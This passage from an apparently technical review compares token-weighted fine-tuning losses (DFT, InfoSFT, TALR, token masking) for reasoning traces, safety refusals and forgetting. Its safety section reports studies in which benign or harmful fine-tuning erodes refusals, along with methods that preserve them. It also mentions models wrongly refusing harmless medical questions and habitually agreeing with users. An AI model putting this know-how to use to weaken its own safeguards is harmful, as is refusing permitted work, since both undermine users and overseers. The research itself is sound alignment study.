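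However, at least 93 percent of the least likely 1 percent of tokens come from the more uncertain half of positions. In the other half, where entropy is below 0.01, the model samples something other than its most likely token at most 0.13 percent of the time. Those samples make up at most 0.07 percent of all tokens, which is 7 percent of the least likely 1 percent. The published figures don't show how many of the unlikely tokens fall in the top fifth of positions by entropy.

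Huang and colleagues also compared word clouds of the two groups at the first step of RL on Qwen3-14B-Base. The least likely 1 percent of tokens often included "But", "Wait", "Perhaps" and "Alternatively". The 1 percent with the highest entropy were mainly line breaks and mathematical terms such as "sqrt" and "times". This seems to be the reverse of Wang and colleagues' finding, but Wang and colleagues averaged entropy over all uses of a word, while Huang and colleagues picked out individual occurrences. The two studies also used different models. A word cloud can't show whether a given "Wait" changed the outcome.

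### Do unlikely tokens get too much weight in reinforcement learning?

Two RL papers from 2025 appear to give opposite advice about unlikely tokens. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* argues that their large gradients interfere with learning from likely tokens. Among rewarded tokens that already had a probability above 0.75, slightly fewer than half became more likely after one training step, although in theory an update should make every rewarded token more likely. One of the paper's remedies reduces a token's weight linearly as its probability decreases, much like the partial discounts used in supervised training.

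Huang and colleagues argue that RL eliminates valuable unlikely tokens, which they call "reasoning sparks". When an answer fails, training lowers the probability of all its tokens, including a "wait" that was a sensible attempt to reconsider. Eventually the model uses such words only where they are already highly probable, and stops exploring other approaches. Rewarding high entropy everywhere made things worse, because it also encouraged words such as "cost" and "fine" where they made no sense.

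Their method, Lp-Reg, protects some unlikely tokens in three steps:

- It selects the least likely tokens in each training batch, about 1 percent, and keeps only those from answers that scored below average.
- It treats a token as noise if its probability is no more than 2 percent of the favourite's at that position, and leaves it unprotected.
- For the rest, it removes the noise from the model's distribution, rescales what remains, and adds a forward-KL penalty that grows if the model abandons the remaining options.

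On Qwen3-14B-Base, Lp-Reg averaged 60.17 on five mathematics tests, compared with 57.43 for the standard RL method. On Qwen2.5-32B, the scores were 52.54 and 48.56. These are each method's best scores during training, so they tend to overstate the performance of all the methods. Applying the same protection to the 1 percent of tokens with the highest entropy did not improve results. Without the noise filter, training collapsed.

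The filter relies on differences in probability among unlikely tokens. Among tokens with a probability below 0.1, words such as "wait" and "perhaps" had a higher average probability throughout training than words such as "cost" and "fine". Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a threshold can't separate the two groups perfectly. They also hand-picked the example words, so the gap doesn't show how well the filter works on other tokens.

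The two papers are more compatible than their titles suggest, since both find that RL changes the model too strongly at unlikely tokens. Discounting these tokens weakens updates that lower their probability as well as updates that raise it, so it could protect a "wait" that appeared in a failed answer. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't train against failed answers, so discounting a demonstrated "wait" only weakens the update that would teach it.

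### Why sampled tokens are weaker evidence

These RL results concern tokens that the model wrote itself, whereas someone else wrote the tokens in a demonstration. If the model gives "Wait" a probability of 0.0001 at some position, it would sample "Wait" there about once in 10,000 attempts. RL would therefore almost never have a chance to reward it, but demonstrations can include it every time.

Confident conflicts, where the demonstration contradicts a confident model, are therefore almost absent from RL data. At positions with entropy below 0.01, the model samples something other than its most likely token in at most about one case in 760, whereas a demonstrator may do so at any rate. Confident conflicts include many of the new facts, errors and unfamiliar behaviours that the debate over discounting is about. Lp-Reg would treat most of them as noise too. For example, when the most likely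 token has a probability of 0.95, its filter excludes any token with a probability of 0.019 or less.

RL also uses information that a demonstration lacks. Whether it raises an unlikely token's probability depends on how the sampled answers containing that token score, while SFT raises the probability of every demonstrated token, useful or not. The RL experiments make it plausible that unlikely tokens can be turning points, but they can't show how often this is true of unlikely tokens in demonstrations.

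### Discounting on long reasoning traces

Two experiments test discounted losses on demonstrations with a lot of backtracking and self-checking. Both use DeepSeek-R1's solutions from OpenR1-Math, but they reach opposite conclusions.

In the first, by Wu and colleagues, DFT beat SFT by an average of nine points across five tests when used to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. On AIME 2024, the hardest of the five, the model scored 4.16 both before training and after SFT, but 9.79 after DFT.

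The second experiment comes from *InfoSFT*, which introduces a discount that gives most weight to tokens of middling probability. *InfoSFT* trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 70,000 solutions of up to 8,192 tokens, each with its reasoning between two special markers, followed by the answer. "Average" below is the percentage of sampled answers that were correct, and pass@8 again allows eight attempts at each problem.

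| Training | AIME 2024: average / pass@8 | AMC: average / pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3 / 33.3 | 43.7 / 70.5 |
| SFT, one pass | 14.6 / 40.0 | 49.2 / 75.9 |
| SFT, two passes | 20.0 / 43.3 | 52.4 / 80.7 |
| DFT | 8.8 / 16.7 | 38.1 / 62.7 |
| InfoSFT | 13.8 / 26.7 | 47.5 / 73.5 |
| SFT, then DFT | 12.5 / 30.0 | 33.6 / 59.0 |
| SFT, then InfoSFT | 20.8 / 50.0 | 50.9 / 76.4 |

DFT made the model worse on all four measures, while two passes of SFT improved all four. SFT followed by InfoSFT did best on AIME, but its pass@8 lead over two passes of SFT was only two problems out of 30.

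The limits on length may explain much of the disagreement. In their main mathematics experiments, Wu and colleagues capped training inputs at 2,048 tokens and the models' answers at 4,096. For OpenR1-Math, they report changing only the number of training passes. If the same caps applied, many of the longer solutions would have been incomplete or missing from training, and a model that had learned to reason at length could have reached the limit before giving its answer. That would hurt SFT more than DFT if SFT teaches long reasoning better. *InfoSFT* allowed answers of about 16,000 tokens. Its starting model also already followed instructions, so it had less to gain from learning the expected answer format.

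The *InfoSFT* result also agrees with the experiment by Yu, Liang and colleagues on long solutions, where SFT beat the loss equivalent to DFT on all four models.

### Does the model lose the habit of checking?

The clearest evidence that discounting unlikely tokens can keep a model from learning an unfamiliar habit comes from the marker that opens the reasoning in the *InfoSFT* experiment. Every demonstration begins with this marker, so the model had tens of thousands of chances to learn it. Neither DFT nor InfoSFT, used alone, taught the model to produce it, because its starting probability was so low. The model would have far fewer chances to learn a fact that appears in only one demonstration.

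Backtracking may be easier to learn than the marker. Huang and colleagues found that pretrained models often produce words such as "wait", so these words may keep enough weight under a discount to become more common. However, often only the first word of a self-check is unlikely. After "Wait", the model may give "let me check that" a fairly high probability. DFT would then train the model mainly to continue a check and do little to train it to start one.

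This can't be the whole reason for DFT's poor results. One pass of SFT made the opening marker and other unfamiliar tokens more likely, which should have removed the obstacle. Yet a further pass with DFT lowered the AMC average from 49.2 to 33.6, which is below the score for DFT alone. Part of the cause may be that DFT tends to make a model's output nearly deterministic, and a model that strongly favours one continuation has little chance to recover from a bad one. InfoSFT avoids that loss of variety, and applying it after the same SFT pass raised the AMC average slightly.

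Neither experiment measures how often the trained models backtrack or whether backtracking corrects mistakes. Counting backtracks would require care, because words such as "Wait" don't always mark a useful change of direction. In one answer printed in *InfoSFT*, a model that had learned the reasoning format calculates a fraction correctly as 109/33, then writes "Wait" dozens of times and repeats the same calculation before accepting the result.

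## What happens to safety behaviours the base model rarely shows?

A refusal, like a long reasoning trace, depends on an opening that the base model may almost never write. Developers add safety demonstrations largely because the base model does the wrong thing without them. The demonstrations might refuse a dangerous request, correct a user's mistake or admit uncertainty. Since developers choose these examples partly because the base model is unlikely to produce them, low probability is a poor sign of noise in safety data.

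Some unlikely refusals are mistakes. A demonstrator may refuse a harmless question, and the "Sorry" that opens that refusal can be as unlikely as the "Sorry" that opens a justified one.

### Where aligned and base models differ

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compares "aligned" models, which developers have trained to follow instructions and decline harmful requests, with their base versions. The researchers had the aligned model write a response by always taking its most likely token, then looked up each token's rank in the base model's distribution for the same context. When the chat version of Llama-2-7B wrote the responses, 77.7 percent of its tokens were also the base model's most likely token, and 92.2 percent were among the base model's top three.

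The remaining tokens, which had a probability of at most 25 percent under the base model, included many openings and connectives such as "Thank", "Here" and "However", as well as "cannot", "sorry" and "Instead". Lin and colleagues call most of these tokens stylistic, including safety disclaimers. That fairly describes the wording, but "cannot", unlike "Thank", can change more than the tone of a response, because it can determine whether the user gets dangerous instructions.

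Aligned and base models differ most at the start of a response. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that, on 330 harmful requests, the KL divergence between the two was much higher over the first few tokens than later. They also gave two base models the opening words of a refusal and let them write the rest. The table shows how often the responses were harmful.

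| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

These base models could already continue a refusal but seldom started one. Discounting unlikely tokens would therefore reduce the weight on the few opening words the models need to learn and keep it on words they could already write.

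### Which tokens carry the refusal?

Two papers from 2026 try to identify these words. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues had an aligned model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, respond to harmful questions. At each position in the responses, they subtracted the base model's probability for every vocabulary token from the aligned model's. They then averaged the differences for each token and kept the 50 tokens with the largest averages. The top ten include "I", "cannot" and "assistant", but also "or" and the comma. Many of the safety tokens are therefore ordinary ones that matter only in context.

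They then changed the base model's logits for these 50 tokens as it responded to harmful prompts. Adding 5 to each logit cut the share of harmful responses from 33.5 to 0.5 percent, while the same change to random tokens resulted in 35.0 percent. Adding 5 multiplies a token's odds against an unboosted token by about 148, enough to raise a probability of 0.02 to 0.75. Such a large boost at every position could also make responses harmless by garbling them. Blocking the 50 tokens raised the harmful share only to 41.5 percent, so the base model had other ways to avoid a harmful answer.

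In *Guardrails in Logit Space*, Bach and Tran (2026) took the words "I", "cannot" and "can't" from typical refusals and penalised changes in the logits of one or more of them during later fine-tuning. Without the penalty, LoRA training on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful responses to test prompts from zero to 31.7 percent. With the penalty on "I" alone, the rate stayed at zero. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the rate after training was 14.5 percent without the penalty and 1.5 percent with it.

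### The same discount on two models

The refusal in the kiln response begins with "Sorry". The base model gives that token a probability of 0.02, so SFT pushes it up by 0.98 and DFT by only 0.0196.

Suppose a developer starts from an aligned model that gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.98 and "To", which would begin the instructions, 0.02. If a new demonstration explains how to switch off the lock, SFT pushes "To" up by 0.98 and DFT by 0.0196. DFT's discount therefore slows the aligned model's loss of the refusal, just as it slowed the base model's learning of it.

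The two-token model of learning applies to both cases. If the demonstrated opening starts with a probability of 0.02, it takes 4.9 units of training time to reach 0.5 with SFT and 57 with DFT.

| Training time | Probability of the demonstrated opening, SFT | Probability of the demonstrated opening, DFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.025 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.19 |
| 60 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
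| 100 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

DFT delays the change but doesn't prevent it. The delay ends abruptly because the push grows as the token becomes more likely. A developer who tested the aligned model at time 50 would see it usually refuse, but by time 60 it would usually comply.

DFT therefore protects the model's existing habits, good or bad. If a model habitually agrees with users, DFT slows its learning from demonstrations that begin by correcting the user. It also slows an aligned model's learning to answer harmless medical questions that it wrongly refuses. Because DFT's weight depends only on *p*, a developer can't use it to preserve some of these habits while changing others.

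### Stock refusals and natural ones

Repetition might help a model learn refusals despite the discount, because many of them begin with the same few words. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on harmful requests, each paired with the same refusal. With ordinary training, the model reproduced the refusal almost perfectly within about 100 steps, even on harmful requests it had not seen. It learned an irrelevant fixed sentence just as quickly.

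They also measured Llama-3-8B's loss on different responses to the same harmful requests before any of this training. The fixed refusal had a loss of 6.74, close to the 7.09 of an arbitrary fixed string, while safe responses written for each request had a loss of 1.23. If these are averages per token, the typical token probabilities are about 0.1 percent for the refusal and 29 percent for the tailored responses. At 0.1 percent, the two-token model learns about a hundred times more slowly with DFT than with SFT.

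It is unclear whether repetition could make up for such a gap. Even with repetition, DFT failed to teach the marker that opens a reasoning trace, but that marker may have been much less likely than "Sorry".

Developers could instead rewrite safety demonstrations in words the model is more likely to produce. Zhang and colleagues used responses that explain why each request is harmful. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses after safety training and again after further fine-tuning.

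| Model | Direct refusals: after safety training / after further fine-tuning | Tailored responses: after safety training / after further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3 / 74.8 | 28.8 / 58.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9 / 86.5 | 10.5 / 70.1 |

The tailored responses left both models safer at each stage, but did not clearly make safety last longer. The harmful share rose by about 60 points on Mistral with either kind of response, and on Qwen it rose slightly more with the tailored ones. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also rewrites safety demonstrations to resemble the model's own output, and reports similar or better safety with less damage to reasoning.

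Rewriting makes the average token more likely, but the token that turns the model away from a harmful answer can remain improbable. A long, fluent explanation can have a low average loss even if its first word is improbable, and DFT would still discount that word.

Some safety demonstrations are improbable by design. Qi and colleagues wanted a model to recover after it had begun a harmful answer, so they wrote 256 examples in which the response starts harmfully and then switches to a refusal. They acknowledge that such text isn't coherent. But after training on these examples mixed with ordinary ones, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued a harmful opening of ten tokens in 2.9 percent of cases, down from 51.5 percent. A filter for unnatural text would discard the token where the refusal begins, and so remove the switch that the example is meant to teach.

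### Do refusals survive ordinary fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning can damage refusals even when the data contains nothing harmful. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), two Llama 3 models complied with none of the harmful test requests before training on 100 harmless Alpaca examples, and with 59.6 and 85.7 percent of them afterwards. Two other abilities the models had acquired declined much less. Fine-tuning can also damage a model's ability to stop after it has begun a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) tested a model trained to refuse even after 100 tokens of a harmful answer, and 50 training steps on Alpaca cut its refusal rate at that point from 90 to 10 percent.

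The calculation for the kiln doesn't directly apply to this damage, because harmless data contains no demonstration that contradicts a refusal. DFT would help only if the damage came from tokens to which the aligned model assigns low probability, such as those that open a response abruptly in an unfamiliar style. Qi and colleagues suggest that early tokens also matter in harmless fine-tuning. However, *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) finds that some tokens in the middle and later parts of a response also make unsafe behaviour more likely.

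*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) provides indirect evidence that training on unlikely tokens makes models less safe. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) made models significantly less safe, while reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers left safety almost unchanged. Reinforcement learning rarely trains on very unlikely tokens, but it also differs from SFT in rewarding answers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of those tokens.

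The nearest thing to a test of discounting comes from Qi and colleagues, who multiply each token's SFT gradient by

2 / (1 + (*p*/*p*₀)^β)

Here *p*₀ is the original aligned model's probability for the demonstrated token, *p* is the current model's, and β sets how strictly the method limits change. The method uses β = 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. This weight moves in the opposite direction from DFT's, as a token with *p*₀ = 0.02 and β = 2 illustrates.

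| Current *p* | DFT weight | Weight in the method of Qi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.003 |

DFT slows the first steps away from the aligned model, but later steps get faster. The other method allows the first steps and resists more strongly as the model moves further away, so it is much better suited to preserving a refusal over a long training run.

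After SFT on a set of dialogue summaries, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful responses to 23.4 percent of harmful requests, compared with 3.2 percent with this method. Summary quality scored 51.7 with SFT and 50.1 with the method. When all the training examples were harmful, the model gave harmful responses to 88.9 percent of harmful requests with SFT and 4.6 percent with the method.

Qi and colleagues' method did less well in tests by Wang and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on school mathematics mixed with 10 percent harmful examples. On one safety benchmark, HarmBench, 94.5 percent of responses were harmful after SFT and 80.0 percent after Qi and colleagues' method, which also reduced mathematics accuracy from 81.65 to 55.95 percent. Wang and colleagues' own method penalises the model when its probabilities for the 50 safety tokens move away from the aligned model's. With this method,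 29.5 percent of responses were harmful and mathematics accuracy was 80.89 percent.

Choosing the right tokens explains only part of that success. In a separate test on news classification, the harmful share was 73 percent with a penalty on the whole vocabulary and 69 percent with the penalty limited to the safety tokens. Giving more weight to the most important of those tokens reduced it to 51.5 percent. It fell furthest, to 10.5 percent, when the aligned model's target probabilities were computed partly from a second pass over the response without the harmful prompt. Like Bach and Tran's method, this one keeps the full SFT loss on every demonstrated token, so neither result shows that discounting low-probability tokens would preserve refusals.

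### The missing experiment

No published work appears to have tested DFT or a close equivalent on safety demonstrations, or measured how well refusals survive later fine-tuning with it. Li, Qiu and colleagues compared SFT with plain *p* on general instructions, but they used an automatic judge to compare the quality of responses, not their safety.

At least one safety method weights tokens in nearly the opposite way to DFT. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to refuse in languages where its safeguards are weak. A teacher copy of the model sees the request in both English and the weaker language, while a student copy sees it only in the weaker language. Each token's weight is the teacher's confidence multiplied by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the student's probability for the teacher's preferred token. At *p* = 0.02, a confident teacher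 gives a weight close to 0.98 before rescaling, compared with DFT's 0.02. Qin and colleagues report safer responses than with existing methods, but their teacher also reasons in English first, which could account for much of the gain.

A decisive experiment would need to test whether discounting low-probability tokens stops a base model from learning safety behaviours, and whether it stops an aligned model from changing its refusals. The first half would fine-tune a base model on ordinary demonstrations mixed with a known number of refusals and corrections of users. The second half would fine-tune an aligned model on three datasets: one entirely harmless, one with a few demonstrations that contradict justified refusals, and one with demonstrations that answer harmless questions the model wrongly refuses. Each half would compare SFT, DFT and a partial discount with a minimum weight.

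The researchers would record the probability of each demonstrated opening throughout training, then count harmful responses and unnecessary refusals on new requests. They would need to compare the methods at equal performance on the ordinary task, because a method that learns less of everything will seem to preserve more. They would also need to keep training well beyond the usual stopping point, since DFT's protection may disappear suddenly.

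If the calculation is right, DFT will be slow to teach refusals to the base model and slow to remove them from the aligned one, whether or not those refusals were justified. If DFT teaches refusals about as fast as SFT, repetition across demonstrations probably matters more than the starting probability. If training on harmless data erodes refusals as much under DFT as under SFT, the damage probably doesn't come from unlikely tokens.

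## Does learning unlikely tokens erase what the model could already do?

A model can lose general abilities as well as refusals during fine-tuning. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that SFT lowered scores on general abilities, such as following instructions and understanding several languages, by 33.2 points on average. In one test, a model's mathematics accuracy rose from 40.6 to 65.0 percent, but the model did not follow the requested format.

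Such losses give defenders of discounting an argument that applies even when the unlikely tokens are correct. Teaching the kiln's fault code may not be worthwhile, even though the code is correct, if the model loses some of its arithmetic ability.

### Why an unlikely token could be costly

A model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update for one prompt can change its replies to others. Suppose an update raises the logit of "exhaust" by 1. If the token's probability was 0.0001, it rises only to about 0.0003. But if the same update also adds 1 to the logit of a token with probability 0.3 in an unrelated context, that probability rises to 0.54. Large corrections can therefore harm other predictions more than they improve the intended one.

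Researchers often measure how far fine-tuning has moved a model by the KL divergence from the base model's distribution to the fine-tuned model's. With only two possible tokens, raising one token's probability from 0.5 to 0.9 gives a divergence of 0.51, while raising it from 0.02 to 0.9 gives 2.16. *PriFT* uses a token's surprisal under the base model as a rough measure of how far learning that token would move the model.

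### Does distance from the base model predict forgetting?

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They trained dozens of models with SFT and with RL under different settings, then tested each on the new task and on six benchmarks of older abilities. RL improved performance on the new task with almost no loss of older abilities. With SFT, models that did better on the new task had lost more of their older abilities, and in mathematics even small gains came with sharp losses.

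To find out what drives the losses, they used a small network that they could train many times. It had learned to label pictures of digits and clothes, and they fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many ways of answering were equally correct. They measured forgetting as the drop in accuracy on clothes. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each measure explained, where 1 means all of it.

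| Measure of change | Variation in forgetting explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, base to fine-tuned model, on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL divergence in the other direction | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance | 0.80 |
| Change in internal activations | 0.52–0.55 |
| Change in parameters | 0.34–0.58 |

For the language models, KL divergence explained 0.71 of the variation.

Shenfeld and colleagues also ran a more direct test on the small network, training it with SFT on the correct labels closest to its starting distribution. Suppose the network gives an even digit the label 0 with probability 0.05 and the other even labels a combined probability of 0.75. Demonstrations that always use 0 have a KL divergence of 3.0 from the starting distribution, while demonstrations that use all the even labels in the network's existing proportions have a divergence of only 0.22. With the closest correct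 labels, the network forgot even less than with RL. The amount of forgetting thus depends on how likely the correct demonstrations are under the starting model.

RL stays close to the base model because it trains on responses the current model generates. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that sampling from a model and keeping only the correct responses gives the distribution closest to that model among all distributions that are always correct. On the chemistry questions, RL that learned only from its own correct answers preserved old abilities about as well as the full RL method. A method that learned from other models' right and wrong answers forgot about as much as SFT.

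The researchers acknowledge that they don't know why a larger KL shift on a new task damages old ones. They deliberately varied the size of the shift only in the small network, so the evidence from language models is correlational.

### Training on the model's own text

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT and RL on instruction-following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and an arithmetic game called Countdown. The SFT demonstrations were correct responses from a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. "Gain" is the rise, in points, in accuracy on the new task, and "drop" is the average fall on the other tasks, so a negative drop is an improvement.

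| Model and new task | SFT: gain / drop | RL: gain / drop |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

RL usually includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, but removing it made little difference except for the Llama models on IFEval.

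If unlikely tokens caused most of SFT's forgetting, a model should forget little when it trains on its own correct responses, which contain few very unlikely tokens. Chen and colleagues tested this method, which they call Self-SFT. On the two smallest models, it caused less forgetting than SFT on a larger model's responses in three of six comparisons and more in the other three. After training on MMLU, Llama-3.2-1B lost 34.6 points with its own responses and 28.9 with the larger model's.

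Having the model write new responses at the start of each pass through the data did help, matching or beating SFT's accuracy on the new task with little or no forgetting. It seems that the text must stay close to what the model would write as training proceeds, and that a high probability at the start of training isn't enough. Repeating the same responses may also push already likely tokens towards certainty, which discounting unlikely tokens would not prevent.

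These results also complicate the link between KL divergence and forgetting. Across tasks and the two smallest models, the correlation was 0.52, and after MMLU training both models had lower divergence with Self-SFT but forgot more. The correlation is weak partly because it pools very different tasks, since most divergences on Countdown were in the hundreds and those on MMLU were below 50.

It is also puzzling that RL preserves any old behaviour, because a model trained on a mode-seeking objective might be expected to abandon it. Chen and colleagues simulated forward and reverse KL divergence using one bell curve for old knowledge and another for the new task. When the model had a single peak, reverse KL caused slightly more forgetting than forward KL. When it had two, reverse KL moved the second peak to the new task and left the first largely intact, while forward KL took probability from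 the old peak. But reverse KL also began to cause forgetting when the new task was further from the old knowledge, as may be the case for a behaviour that the base model almost never shows.

### Masking the tokens with high perplexity

Unlike those two studies, *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) changes the weight of individual tokens. Its method, Selective Token Masking, ignores every token with a perplexity above 2.5. A single token's perplexity is the inverse of its probability, so these are the tokens to which the model gave a probability below 0.4 before training. They make up 20 to 24 percent of the tokens.

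They trained instruction-following models with LoRA on Python problems (MBPP) or mathematics (MATH) and tested them on other code, mathematics and science benchmarks. The figures are percentage changes from each model's original score.

| Model and training data | SFT: new task / old tasks | Masking: new task / old tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, MBPP | −21.8 / −38.2 | 0.0 / +0.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MATH | −22.8 / −36.7 | +7.8 / −2.9 |
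| Llama 3 8B, MBPP | −2.2 / −34.7 | +3.2 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | −17.8 / −14.1 | +6.4 / −0.3 |

SFT made the models worse even at the task they were trained on, so it is a weak baseline here. On MBPP, Gemma with masking kept its old abilities but showed no measurable improvement on the test.

The controls raise further doubts. When the researchers masked a random quarter of the tokens, Gemma's performance loss on old tasks fell from 38.2 to 8.6 percent. Masking the most predictable quarter reduced it to 7.9 percent, even though those tokens have almost no gradient, so leaving them out should hardly matter. The unmasked run may have gone unusually badly. Masking the least predictable quarter still did best, but its advantage over the other two masks was only 8 or 9 points.

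Masking might also work only because it changes the model's parameters so little. When Llama was trained on MBPP, its parameters changed by 17.75 with SFT and 0.55 with masking. Wu, Tam and colleagues therefore restrained SFT with dropout and weight decay, two standard ways to limit overfitting, until the parameters changed about as little as with masking. That model gained 2.9 percent on MBPP but lost 11.2 percent on the old tasks, while a masked model gained 3.1 percent on MBPP and 1.9 percent on the old tasks. This is better evidence that the choice of tokens matters. However, SFT with a KL penalty gained 2.2 percent on MBPP and lost only 0.2 percent on the old tasks, with a reported parameter change of zero. If a practically unchanged model can gain 2.2 percent, the masked model's gain could also be noise.

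### Token-Adaptive Loss Reweighting and smaller learning rates

A developer who wants smaller updates can also lower the learning rate. *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* (2025) finds that this greatly reduces the loss of general abilities while keeping comparable performance on the new task. It does not remove the loss in every case, so the paper adds a discount called Token-Adaptive Loss Reweighting (TALR). *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the weight on each token's loss as

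*w* = max(exp(−ℓ/τ), 0.01), where ℓ = −log *p*

As in DFT, no gradient flows through the weight. The exponential equals *p*^(1/τ), so τ = 1 gives DFT's weight with a floor of 0.01. At each step, τ is the median of the responses' average losses in the batch.

| Token probability *p* | Weight at τ = 0.5 | Weight at τ = 1 | Weight at τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
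| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

TALR thus discounts more steeply when the model predicts the batch well, and it can discount moderately unlikely tokens more than DFT does. But its floor on token weights limits how much it slows learning of the least likely tokens. In the two-token model of learning, a token that starts at a probability of 0.0001 would need at most about 1,000 units of training time to reach 0.5, compared with 10 for SFT and 10,000 for DFT.

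Lower learning rates account for much of what masking appeared to achieve. When Wu, Tam and colleagues cut the rate for Llama on MBPP from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 1 × 10⁻⁷, SFT's performance drop on old tasks shrank from 34.7 to 1.6 percent, and its 2.2 percent drop on the new task became a 1.3 percent gain. Masking at the lower rate was still ahead, but by only a few points, with gains of 2.2 percent on the new task and 1.4 percent on the old ones.

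### Does discounting forget less only because it learns less?

With almost any fine-tuning method, a model will forget less if it is trained more gently, for example with a lower learning rate. Suppose SFT raises scores by 20 points on a new task and lowers them by 10 on old ones, while training with a discounted loss raises them by 12 and lowers them by 1. If SFT with a lower learning rate also produces a 12-point gain and a 1-point drop, the developer could get the same result without the discount by changing one setting.

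A fair comparison therefore requires training models with each method at many learning rates and for different lengths of time, then plotting a curve for each method of the gain on the new task against the ability retained. One method is better than another only where its models retain more ability at the same gain, or gain more for the same loss of ability.

*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) partly addresses this by including SFT at a lower learning rate among its baselines. Its experiment trained Qwen3-4B on Galician. The first column of figures is the win rate against the starting model, adjusted for ties, and the second is the average change on four tests of general ability.

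| Method | Win rate on Galician | Change in general ability |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 89.0% | −14.3 |
| SFT, smaller learning rate | 77.5% | −0.7 |
| TALR | 77.5% | −0.9 |
| Selective Token Masking | 81.5% | −1.0 |
| DFT | 80.0% | +2.4 |

All three discounts learned less Galician than SFT did at its usual rate. TALR was almost indistinguishable from SFT at the smaller rate. On a second model it was worse on both measures, with a win rate of 93.0 percent compared with SFT's 94.0 percent, and a loss of 3.8 points compared with 1.8. DFT did better than SFT at the smaller rate on both measures, so the objection doesn't fully explain its result. But its lead on Galician is only 2.5 points, and we can't tell from a single run of each method what would happen at other rates. *When to Adapt* (2026) also uses TALR and lower learning rates as controls, to test whether limiting the size of updates is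 enough to prevent forgetting.

Shenfeld and colleagues drew full curves for RL and SFT, but not for discounted losses. Their lowest SFT learning rate was 1 × 10⁻⁵, so the curves may miss the lower rates at which SFT forgets least. Chen and colleagues varied the learning rate and the number of passes for Self-SFT. The lower rate reduced forgetting, but even with more passes the model didn't match the higher rate's accuracy on the new task. Wu, Tam and colleagues tried six rates for Llama but measured SFT's forgetting at only two. *InfoSFT* compares SFT, DFT and its own weighting along such a curve for science questions.

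## Which model should judge whether a token is surprising?

Most of the discounts discussed so far take their weights from the model being trained, whose probabilities change with every update. A developer can use a different reference model instead, and the choice can decide which tokens lose their weight. These invented probabilities are for two tokens in the kiln response:

| Reference model | "exhaust" (correct) | "180" (wrong) |
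|---|---|---|
| Base model, frozen before fine-tuning | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Model being trained, partway through | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| Stronger general model | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| Model trained on the kiln's service manual | 0.90 | 0.02 |

The base model cannot tell which of the two tokens, "exhaust" or the waiting time, is wrong. The model being trained now gives "exhaust" a lower probability than it did before training, because most of the other fault codes in the demonstrations concern the thermocouple. The stronger model can do the arithmetic, so it gives the wrong waiting time a very low probability, but it has never seen this kiln's fault codes either. Only the model trained on the manual gives "exhaust" a high probability.

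### The model being trained

Using the model being trained requires no extra computation, because training already computes its probabilities. The drawback is the feedback already seen with new facts, where DFT gives a token more weight as it becomes more likely. For a single token this stops by itself, since the push *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks as *p* approaches 1. But tokens share parameters, so updates for heavily weighted tokens can lower the probability of lightly weighted ones.

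*PriFT* measures how fast this happens in LLaMA-2-7B, trained with DFT on 10,000 medical exam questions. On the response tokens of 64 held-out examples, the correlation between the model's starting and current probabilities dropped to about 0.8 early in training.

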